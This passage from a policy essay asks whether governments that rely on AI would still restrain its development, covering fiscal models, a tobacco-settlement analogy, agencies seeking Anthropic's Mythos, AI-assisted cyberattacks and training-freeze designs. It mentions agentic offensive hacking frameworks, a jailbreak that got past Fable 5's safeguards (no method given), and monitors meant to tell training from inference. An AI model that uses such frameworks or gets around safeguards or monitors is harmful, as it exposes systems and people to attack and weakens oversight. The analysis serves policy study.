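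In modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, debt stops rising relative to the economy only in the most optimistic AI scenario, which combines strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). A later analysis by the same group found that the fiscal benefit of AI would be limited under current tax policies (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Wolfers calculates that the economy would need to grow by roughly 6% a year after inflation to make the debt sustainable, and adds that economists would be thrilled if AI raised growth from 2% to 3% (*Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, 2026).

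The most hopeful figure comes from Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026). A surge in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to as little as 2% by 2036, which is worth $2.2 trillion. As Bove explains, the paper then takes more than half of this away again:

- People would live longer, adding as many as 3 million people of retirement age, who draw pensions and use public health care.
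- Income would move from wages to more lightly taxed profits.
- About 6 million fewer people might be working, and many would need support.
- Higher interest rates would add around $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
- Rivalry with other countries could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over a decade.

About $1 trillion a year would remain. Finance ministers would want that money, and a government that had already promised to spend it would be very reluctant to hear that it might come late. That money depends on a surge that has barely started, if at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth was still small.

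### What a delay would cost

How much would restraint cost a government that is hoping for this growth? The simplest case is a country with debt of 100% of GDP and no primary deficit, which means that its taxes cover all its spending except interest. The debt then changes only through interest and growth:

debt ratio next year = debt ratio this year × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

If the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4%, the debt-to-GDP ratio stays at 100%. Suppose AI would raise growth to 4.5%, and restraint would delay that increase.

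| When the growth bonus starts | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 95.3% of GDP |
| After one year | 95.8% |
| After five years | 97.6% |
| Never | 100% |

A one-year delay adds about half a point of GDP to the debt, or $150 billion at the economy's present size. The large US primary deficit matters much more, and most of the debt problem would exist with or without AI. A primary deficit of 2% of GDP would by itself raise the debt-to-GDP ratio to 120% in ten years, close to the official projection. The AI bonus would lower that to 115%, and a one-year delay would again add about half a point.

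The formula leaves out the extra tax that faster growth brings in, which shrinks the deficit if spending does not rise as well. This effect accounts for much of the Brookings estimate. The formula also ignores that an investment boom tends to push up interest rates, which has the opposite effect. If AI raised growth and interest rates by half a point each, the ratio in the simple case would not fall.

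A minister should worry more about lost output than about the debt. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth but does so a year late, GDP will be about 0.5% smaller in every later year than it would otherwise be, a loss of around $170 billion a year. Some people expect AI to add far more to growth. A delay would then cost more, but the country could also better afford it. If AI added ten points, the debt would fall to 40% of GDP in ten years, or to 44% with a year's delay.

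These figures also assume that restraint delays the whole bonus. A training freeze would still let companies expand their use of existing models, which many have hardly begun to do, so a short freeze would probably cost less than estimated.

### Why falling share prices could cost more

A fall in share prices would be much more visible than a delay in the extra growth from AI, and it could cost the treasury more. The AI bust in Furman's simulation would leave GDP about 0.75% smaller after two years. That alone would raise debt from 100% of GDP to almost 101%, a larger increase than a one-year delay would cause after ten years.

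Lost tax revenue would add further to the debt. Bove cites earlier Brookings research on the 1990s, when the stock market and internet boom raised annual federal revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mostly through taxes on capital gains. That extra revenue disappeared within a decade. If an AI bust reduced revenue by 1% of GDP for two years, it would add two percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, four times as much as the delay would.

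Households would also spend less, Bivens explains, because people spend some of what they gain on shares. If they cut spending by two cents for every dollar they lose, a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $200 billion a year, around 0.6% of GDP. Furman's estimate already includes some of this reduction, so adding the two figures would count that part twice.

Share prices respond to what investors expect, so a credible plan for a training freeze could bring them down within hours. The government would suffer that loss immediately, while any safety benefit would come much later and be less visible. Requiring incident reporting or testing would hardly affect share prices, and requiring a licence for each release might even help the largest companies by keeping out competitors.

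But prices can also fall without regulation. If they are too high, the treasury will eventually lose the revenue anyway, and restraint would only make that happen sooner. After a crash, a government would have less to lose by restricting AI, but it might be so desperate to revive investment that it became less willing to do so. The dot-com crash offers little guidance, because nobody was proposing to restrain the internet for safety reasons.

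### States that live on AI profits

So far the treasury's financial stake in AI has been smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Two essays from 2025 argue that it could become overwhelming in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their people because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in wars, and because they fear strikes and revolts. If AI does the work and the fighting, a state can keep functioning while it gives its people less and less attention. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step, such as automating another office, may look sensible at the time.

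*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares states that depend on revenue from AI to those that depend on oil. A government with oil can pay its soldiers and officials with the revenue, so it has less need to educate its people or let them build businesses it could tax. It can also buy off or suppress anyone who complains. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies, which would lose their reason to invest in people once machines did the work. They mainly propose spreading the technology widely and strengthening democracy, and do not call for a general halt to AI development.

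In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe how governments might come to tax AI systems. As AI replaces labour, governments can no longer raise enough from wages and may have to tax what people consume. Later, highly autonomous AI systems might themselves use a growing share of resources, for example to build more computers. Taxes on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

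Korinek and Lockwood treat this last tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Taking too much now leaves less to take later, so a patient government lets the stock grow. A treasury that thought this way would be a clear case of progress dependence, the need for AI to go on improving, because it would be counting on revenue from the next decade's AI to pay that decade's pensions.

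One objection is that scholars disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that becoming more reliant on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states may have had weak institutions before they produced oil. Norway, which Drago and Laine discuss, was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Rich democracies might also remain democratic as they come to rely on AI revenue, provided their institutions stay strong while wages are falling.

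AI profits are also less secure than oil revenue. A country owns the oil under its territory, while an AI company can move, and competitors can copy its methods and push down its prices. The gains may then go to customers, whom governments can tax in the ordinary way. Most countries have no leading AI company. They would lose tax on wages and gain little from the profits, so their treasuries might welcome an international agreement to slow AI development.

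A state that depended on AI profits might still accept a freeze on training new models, because existing models could keep earning money. A freeze could protect that income by preventing newer models from making the existing ones worthless. Oil producers similarly limit their output to keep prices up. The state would oppose a general shutdown, and it would also oppose a freeze if its budget assumed that AI income would keep growing.

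Individual income taxes still supply more than half of US federal revenue, so the United States is far from having a government funded mostly by AI, and its politicians have strong reason to care whether voters have jobs. The essays are better read as an argument about when to act, because a government that waits until then may find it much harder to restrain AI than it would today.

### Tobacco money and the states

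American states have depended on revenue from a dangerous industry before. In 1998, 46 of them settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay them every year indefinitely, with the payments totaling about $206 billion by 2025. The payments vary with cigarette sales, so the states earn more when people smoke more.

In March 2003 Nicholas Byron, a county judge in Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about the risks of "light" cigarettes and ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. According to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*, it said that a bond above $1.5 billion would bankrupt it and warned that it might miss a $2.6 billion payment to the states on 15 April.

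The attorneys general of 37 states asked the judge to make the bond small enough to protect their states' payments. They warned of "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall", according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general, said her aim was "not to bail out big tobacco". More than half of that year's settlement money was going to public health programmes, some of which discouraged smoking. Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, asked the court to consider the "fiscal problems of sister states", many of which had already budgeted the money, the Southeast Missourian reported.

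The states did not always act in the company's interest. They told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment, and 13 states, including California, New York and Texas, did not join the brief. Byron roughly halved the bond that month. He restored it in August after an appeals court objected, and in September the state's supreme court cut it to $6.8 billion (KFF Health News, *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*). The same court ordered the case dismissed in December 2005 (Tobacco Control Laws, *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc* (2005)). It is impossible to know how much the states' brief influenced any of these decisions.

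It is still a case of structural dependence. States that had sued the industry for making their citizens ill were now asking a court to go easier on its largest company. Oklahoma was expecting only $27 million that April, but the payment was due within days and the state had no time to replace it.

The same states went on taxing and restricting smoking. Holmes, King and Babb (2016), in *Stuck in Neutral*, counted 46 states that raised cigarette taxes between 2000 and 2009. California, one of the four that did not, had not signed the brief, so at least 34 of the 37 signatories raised their taxes. The average state tax rose from 73 cents a pack in 2003 to $1.34 in 2009. In 2005, Washington raised its tax by 60 cents and banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. Oklahoma raised its tax by 80 cents. By the end of 2012, 26 states had comprehensive bans like Washington's, up from none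 in 2000.

Settlement money may still have weakened states' efforts to reduce smoking. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, compared states between 1999 and 2006 using an index of those efforts. A state's score tended to fall by 0.316 for each extra dollar it received per resident. That estimate is too large to take literally, because an extra $3 per resident, when the average payment was about $24, would lower a state's score by a full standard deviation. The fall came from the part of the index that measures money and staff, and payments had no significant effect on the parts for policy efforts and capacity. The lower scores seem to reflect states spending the money on other things, such as scholarships and budget deficits, more than protecting smoking. Jayawardhana and colleagues also warn that the cause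 could run the other way, since successful tobacco control reduces sales and therefore payments.

States adopted tobacco controls more slowly after 2009. Only 14 raised cigarette taxes in the next five years, and none introduced a comprehensive smoking ban in 2013 or 2014. Dependence on the payments might have contributed, but the states most willing to act had already done so, and states had just as much incentive to protect the payments in the previous decade, when they adopted more of these measures.

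The case suggests that a government will protect a company from a sudden loss that threatens the government's budget while continuing to tighten the rules on the company's products. For AI, that would mean resisting an order or lawsuit that could bankrupt a major developer, and perhaps accepting testing rules or a gradually falling cap. The comparison is clearly imperfect, because a cigarette tax both reduces smoking and raises money, so restraint helped the states' budgets, whereas a training freeze would raise nothing. A tax on very large training runs would be closer to the tobacco model, since it would slow frontier development and raise revenue for as long as companies kept training.

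## Whether reliance on existing AI requires newer AI

Suppose a government uses AI to process benefit claims and search police video, and relies on the AI industry for part of its tax revenue. It then freezes the training of new models but leaves existing ones in use. If the third premise is right that dependence on AI extends to its continued development, some of the government's work should begin to fail.

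Nothing at the benefits agency requires a newer AI model. The model that reads payslips now will still be able to read them in three years if someone maintains the servers. Benefit rules will change, but a language model can usually follow a rule it never saw in training if the agency includes the text of the rule with each claim.

Police would keep their face-scanning vans and report-writing software if governments restrained the development of newer AI. Only intelligence analysts may be worse off later, if the people they watch learn to fool the current model.

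If share prices fell, the freeze would affect the treasury from the first day, although companies that sell or use existing AI would go on paying tax. So this government could be unable to pay claimants without AI, yet the freeze would affect it mainly through tax receipts.

### More copies of the same model

In a crisis the agency also has to handle more claims, which it can do by running more copies of the model it already has. The invented agency receives 1,000,000 claims a month, of which staff can process 400,000. If one copy of the model takes six minutes per claim and runs day and night, it processes 7,200 claims a month.

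copies needed = (claims received − claims staff can process) ÷ 7,200

| Claims a month | Left for the AI | Copies needed | Mistakes, if the AI gets 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 84 | 18,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 1,100,000 | 153 | 33,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 223 | 48,000 |

If each copy occupies eight chips, handling twice as many claims would take another 1,112 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that a developer needs to train a frontier model. A 10,000-chip training cluster left idle by the freeze could run 1,250 copies. A freeze might therefore make a surge in claims easier to handle, at least for a government that can rent the chips.

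Running more copies does not improve the work, as the last column shows. A future model might make half as many mistakes, and under the freeze the agency would not get that improvement. But it would be no worse off than it was before the freeze, and it can still reduce mistakes by running the model twice on each claim and sending disagreements to staff, or by giving the model longer to reason, which often improves the answer.

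### The halt that Barnett describes

Barnett describes a halt that would work roughly this way, based on the international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. To enforce the agreement's ceiling on training runs, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other states verify this. Developers could still train small models and some models for narrow, safe purposes.

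States would also restrict research into more efficient training, because more efficient training would undermine the cap. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years at the lower rate, and about three at the higher rate. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

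To reduce "the material and political costs of restraint", Barnett would let people keep using existing models. A government could then halt AI development without delaying payments to claimants.

The arrangement relies on monitors that can distinguish training from inference and that rival governments trust. Barnett notes that such monitors still need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Without them, states might have to show each other everything their chips were doing, which a spy agency would strongly oppose. As a last resort, they might switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That would end inference too, and the hypothetical agency would face the backlog of a general shutdown. How much a halt would harm a government that relies on AI may therefore depend on whether engineers can build monitors that rival governments trust.

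### When existing models are too dangerous to keep

Barnett would permit inference only because he judges that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous". He uses that term for a model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help build one that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, a cap on training is no longer enough, because the danger comes from running it.

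Governments would then have to control inference, either by watching for forbidden uses or by letting chips run only approved models. They would have to monitor even clusters of a few chips. They could not rely on deleting the model, because training leaves many copies and nobody knows how to prove to another state that all of them are gone. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

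If regulators withdrew only the newest models, a dependent agency might avoid the worst of this by returning to an older model that had done the job well enough. But it would struggle if it had cut staff after every upgrade and the remaining staff could no longer handle the claims with the older model. Agencies that always move to the latest model for work that does not need it are taking on this risk for little benefit.

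An early freeze leaves government services running, but one that comes after a dangerous model is in wide use may have to interrupt some of them.

### Suppliers, investors and promised models

Even a freeze that permits all inference could hurt a government by damaging its supplier's finances. A company might earn $10 billion a year from customers and spend $6 billion running its models and $7 billion training new ones. It loses $3 billion a year, which investors cover because they expect the next model to earn more. If a freeze ends the spending on training, the company makes a profit of $4 billion. But if it has long contracts for training chips that it cannot cancel, it goes on losing $3 billion, and investors no longer have a reason to cover the loss.

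The government could then lose its supplier, although the model would still exist after the bankruptcy. Creditors would want to sell it or keep it earning money, and rival companies would have comparable models. This looks much more like losing one supplier than a general shutdown, though even a month's backlog is bad enough to worry a minister.

Investors stand to lose more than customers from restraints on AI development. The owners of data centres built for future models could use many of them for inference instead, but perhaps not at the prices they had planned on. A government that had already spent the tax revenue it expected from them would also face a shortfall.

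Governments may also count on a model that does not exist yet. Barnett expects companies may promise benefits from future systems to win public support for continued development. A minister with 600,000 unpaid claims would find it hard to reject a promise that next year's model will clear them. Nothing stops working if that model never arrives. But a minister who has cancelled the training of new caseworkers because of the promise will need the model, and a freeze would then do real harm.

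In all these cases somebody has made a financial or political bet on progress, but the function could continue with existing AI. Cyber defence is different because opponents can make the work harder by improving their own tools.

### How agencies pursued Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations. It kept the model from the public because it considered Mythos too dangerous as a hacking tool. The organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in) so they could repair them before an attacker found them.

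The Pentagon was then phasing out Claude and defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Yet two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency the Pentagon oversees, was using Anthropic's Mythos model (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). One of them said that others in the Pentagon were using it too. It was unclear what the NSA did with the model. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to it through the AI Security Institute.

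Civilian agencies wanted Mythos as well. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the financial system, and the model could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use it, and the office replied by email that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One administration official said of the Energy Department's interest, "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid." Another complained that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, but conceded that it was working.

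White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive that month. Officials then began drafting guidance that would let agencies work with the company again, including on Mythos, and could sidestep the Pentagon's designation. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in", according to The Decoder's *White House moves to restore Anthropic access after Pentagon standoff*.

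This is better evidence for the third premise than anything in welfare or policing. The agencies could buy other companies' models, but they pursued this one, despite some political damage, because they thought it was better at finding flaws. If agencies want each new model this badly, they will presumably want the one after Mythos.

The agencies wanted Mythos, but these accounts do not show that they depended on it. They had been protecting the grid and the banks before it existed, and none of the accounts describes a function that failed for lack of it. A training freeze in May would also have left them free to use it.

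They also didn't need Anthropic to release the model more widely. They were asking to join a short list of users, and a government that wants a powerful hacking tool for itself has good reason to keep it from others. In June the same administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. It evidently could want frontier AI and still restrict who used it, though wanting it would make a halt to American training harder to accept.

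### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

The attacks that officials feared in the spring became more common in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security firms had designed such tools to test their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

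These frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC stressed that they were exploiting old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although future tools may be harder to detect.

The defenders' most urgent work in autumn 2026 was to remove old keys, install updates and take unneeded systems off the internet, none of which required a better model. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable. That is a reason to want better AI for defence, but a government that waited for it would be unprotected in the meantime.

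The argument for needing newer models became stronger on 1 December, when the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) recounts that two models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. The institute identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the results overstate what they could do to a well-guarded network. Even so, a newer model could do something its predecessor could not, and a defender would want to know which flaws it had found.

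The British government already uses AI to uncover vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. Giving up AI altogether would therefore set this work back. It is less clear how much defenders would gain from even better models, because finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the job.

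### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November, American computer systems failed repeatedly within about a week. Microsoft's email service went down for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for four hours, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts. Then the NSA's classified internal network failed.

Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed patches had caused their outages. AI models had found so many flaws that staff were installing large numbers of patches at once, which overwhelmed the systems. The Washington Sun reported this from three unnamed sources, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the failures at the NSA and the banks (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure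 of implementation'*).

Officials gave blander explanations in public. The NSA attributed its trouble to "scheduled routine maintenance", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate and related to "maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, 2026). These statements are consistent with the private ones, since installing a patch is maintenance. The grounded flights are harder to explain, and cabinet members gave several different accounts of them (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026).

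The NSA's patches were for PHP, a very common programming language, and some systems did not restart properly afterwards. Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days, although sources said that intelligence work on the Middle East continued normally. The Next Web had reported in October that researchers found two critical PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. But Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's disruption.

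Repairs have clearly increased. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Mythos had exposed. Jeff Collins, who runs an IT company, told Fortune that AI finds flaws at machine speed, while testing and installing the repairs remain "stuck at human speed".

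A better model could make this imbalance worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an existing model finds 10,000 flaws in a government's software and staff can safely fix 500 a month. If no better model appears, they finish in 20 months. If a new model every six months reveals another 4,000, then 14,000 flaws remain after two years, even though staff have fixed 12,000. A freeze would give staff time to catch up.

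The result changes if newer models also help to test and install the fixes. If staff could complete more than about 670 fixes a month, they would reduce the backlog even with a new model every six months. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not get better models while defenders catch up.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then decline as organisations repair their software. That seems right for any one generation of models, but the number may rise again with each new one.

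### Whether a freeze would slow attackers as well

A freeze that applied to every developer would also limit most attackers, because few of them train their own models. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to exploit the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations. It thought other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. If developers stopped improving those models, the attackers' models would stop improving too, and defenders would have less need for better ones.

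A freeze by one country would do much less. Expert Insights cites an AI Security Institute estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete doubles about every five months. If foreign developers kept up that pace during a two-year American freeze, their models could complete tasks about 28 times as long by the end as at the start. American agencies would have to defend themselves with two-year-old models, and officials would be right to consider that a serious drawback.

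Open-weight models weaken the reply in two ways. First, some attackers have already downloaded copies, and no government can take them back. Second, attackers could still build better frameworks around these models during a freeze, or adapt them for hacking with a small amount of further training. Attackers would probably gain capability more slowly this way than from a new generation of models, and defenders could use the same methods.

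The developers of open-weight models may also refuse to join the freeze. If their models were six months behind the frontier, attackers would have models as capable as the frozen American ones after about six months, and more capable ones after that. The gap may be shorter for finding flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate has warned that researchers could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, and that it is no longer safe to assume that attackers are many months behind.

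A hostile state might also train a model in secret, which is why Barnett insists on chip tracking and international inspection. Cyber defence therefore gives a government a strong reason to reject a freeze that binds only its own companies, but a much weaker reason to reject one if it can verify that other countries are complying. Until there is a verifiable international agreement, officials may keep using the argument against a one-sided freeze to oppose any freeze.

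Officials who want AI for defence can still favour other kinds of restraint. *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that after the outages, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged Clayton both to deploy defensive AI tools and to regulate autonomous agents. Clayton himself emphasised using "the increased compute and the increased capabilities" to counter attackers who scan for flaws.

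One possible compromise would let developers keep training models for cyber defence while the freeze covered everything else. Barnett's design allows training in narrow, safe areas, but it is doubtful that cyber defence would qualify, because a model that finds flaws for a bank to repair can also find them for a thief. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public for this reason.

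## Whether higher costs make governments unwilling to act

A government can depend on a technology, know what restricting it would cost, and restrict it anyway. The fourth premise is that governments that depend on AI will not restrict it, because decision-makers will judge that the extra cost created by dependence outweighs the reasons for restraint.

### Dependence raises the harm as well as the cost

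A government that weighs the consequences restrains AI when

harm it expects to avoid > cost of acting

The expected harm from a disaster depends on its probability as well as its size. If a measure makes a $500 billion disaster less likely by ten percentage points, the government expects to avoid $50 billion in harm. These figures are invented, since nobody has reliable ones for AI.

| Situation | Harm avoided | Cost of acting | Result |
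|---|---|---|---|
| The government hardly uses AI | 50 | 30 | It acts |
| It depends on AI, and failures hurt slightly more | 55 | 60 | It does not act |
| It depends on AI, and failures hurt much more | 70 | 60 | It acts |

The cost of restricting AI doubles once the government depends on it, because the restriction would interrupt services. But dependence also increases the harm that a hijacked model could do. Hijacking a model that drafts press releases would embarrass the ministry, but if the same model decided benefit claims, hundreds of thousands of households may go without money.

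Before this government depended on AI, the harm exceeded the cost of acting by 20. Dependence removes that margin only if it raises the cost by at least 20 more than it raises the harm. The difference is 25 in the middle row, but only 10 in the last row.

The extra harm also strengthens the case for some restraints more than others. Compulsory testing might find a fault in the model an agency already runs, whereas a training freeze does nothing about it. A dependent government could therefore reasonably become stricter about testing and more reluctant to order a shutdown.

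### Costs that voters can trace

Politicians may give more weight to the harm a shutdown causes than to the harm it prevents. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold explained that voters can hold a legislator responsible for an effect only if they notice it, connect it to a government decision, and connect that decision to the legislator. Voters would notice if a benefit payment failed to arrive the week after a shutdown order, and could trace the failure to the order and the legislators who supported it, but they would not notice a disaster that the order prevented.

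In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

Suppose a minister counts the full cost of acting but only 70% of the harm avoided, because much of that harm would fall on a later government. Before the government depends on AI, the minister compares 35 of avoided harm with a cost of 30 and acts. In the last row of the table, dependence has raised both figures, so the minister compares 49 with 60 and does nothing, although the full avoided harm of 70 still exceeds the cost.

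This makes the fourth premise more plausible than the simple comparison suggests. Even when the danger outweighs a government's dependence on AI, that dependence can make restraint more disruptive than a short-sighted politician will accept. After a visible disaster, though, voters can trace the harm to whoever left the system running, which gives the same politician a reason to act quickly.

### Reactors, gas and banks

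States have restrained things they relied on far more heavily than any government yet relies on AI.

| Case | Reliance beforehand | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's nuclear reactors | Over a quarter of electricity in 2010 | All off within 14 months | About ¥3.6 trillion in extra fuel in one year |
| Russian gas in the EU | About 45% of gas imports in 2021 | Down to about 15% in 2023 | About €540 billion set aside in energy aid by January 2023 |
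| Bank capital rules | Most payments and much business lending | Agreed in 2010, phased in by 2019 | An estimated 0.2% of GDP at worst |

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan shut its remaining reactors one at a time. Each had to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and national and local politicians would not let it restart without new safety checks. The gradual shutdown gave the power companies time to buy more gas and restart old oil-fired stations. Large electricity users around Tokyo also had to cut their consumption that summer.

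Dependence on nuclear power led Japan's government to make an exception in the summer of 2012, when it let two reactors at Ohi restart because it feared blackouts around Osaka. The reactors stopped again in September 2013, and the country then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

The economy ministry's fuel estimate doesn't cover the shutdown's effects on health. Household electricity prices rose by about a fifth, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that this caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. Families could not have traced these deaths to the shutdown, but everyone had seen the explosions at Fukushima. The bias towards visible harm therefore favoured restraint in this case, and may have led to too much of it.

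The history of Russian gas gives the fourth premise more support. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas, which was much harder to replace. Germany bought about 55% of its imported gas from Russia. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated in *What if?* (2022) that suddenly losing Russian energy would shrink the German economy by between 0.5% and 3%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz rejected the estimate on television and called relying on such models irresponsible. Scholz condemned the invasion but would not stop buying the gas, which is how a dependent government would behave if the premise is true.

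Russia then made much of the decision for him by reducing deliveries over the summer and stopping the flow through its main pipeline to Germany by early September. German households and factories used less gas, Norway sent more, and Germany opened a floating terminal for liquefied gas in December, less than a year after deciding to build one. The country had a mild recession but avoided the collapse that some industrialists had forecast. It took EU negotiators until December 2025, with other supplies in place, to agree on a law to end the remaining imports of Russian gas by late 2027.

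The aid figure, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, overstates the cost of giving up Russian gas, because gas prices had started to rise before the war. Europe also switched suppliers more than it switched fuels, much as the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models. Still, Scholz's government seems to have overestimated that cost, and a government that has never run its benefits office without AI could easily make the same mistake.

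Governments restrained banks because they depended on them. They rescued banks in 2008 because businesses could not pay staff or suppliers without them. Regulators then agreed on international rules, known as Basel III, that raised the minimum amount of shareholders' money banks must hold to absorb losses. The minimum rose from 2% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets to 7%, including a buffer.

The banks stayed open and had more than eight years to comply. A group of central banks and regulators estimated that the change would leave GDP 0.22% lower at its worst point. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, had forecast that GDP in the big economies would be about 3% lower by 2015. Governments that rely on an industry often rely on its forecasts too, and should expect those forecasts to be pessimistic.

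Congress later weakened some of the restraint, loosening the rules for many medium-sized American banks in 2018. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed lower standards in its own review.

In all three cases, states eventually acted, so the cases cannot show how often dependence prevents action. The action also followed a disaster or a war each time. The states that kept tightening their tobacco rules while relying partly on tobacco revenue did not need a sudden catastrophe, but they had decades of evidence about smoking. Supporters of a training freeze want governments to act before the worst harm from AI has happened, so they have much less evidence to cite.

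### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government took two frontier models out of service even though its own agencies wanted them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

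Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

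Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to an official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

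Lutnick explained in his letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak separately. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this with the company (Fortune, 2026).

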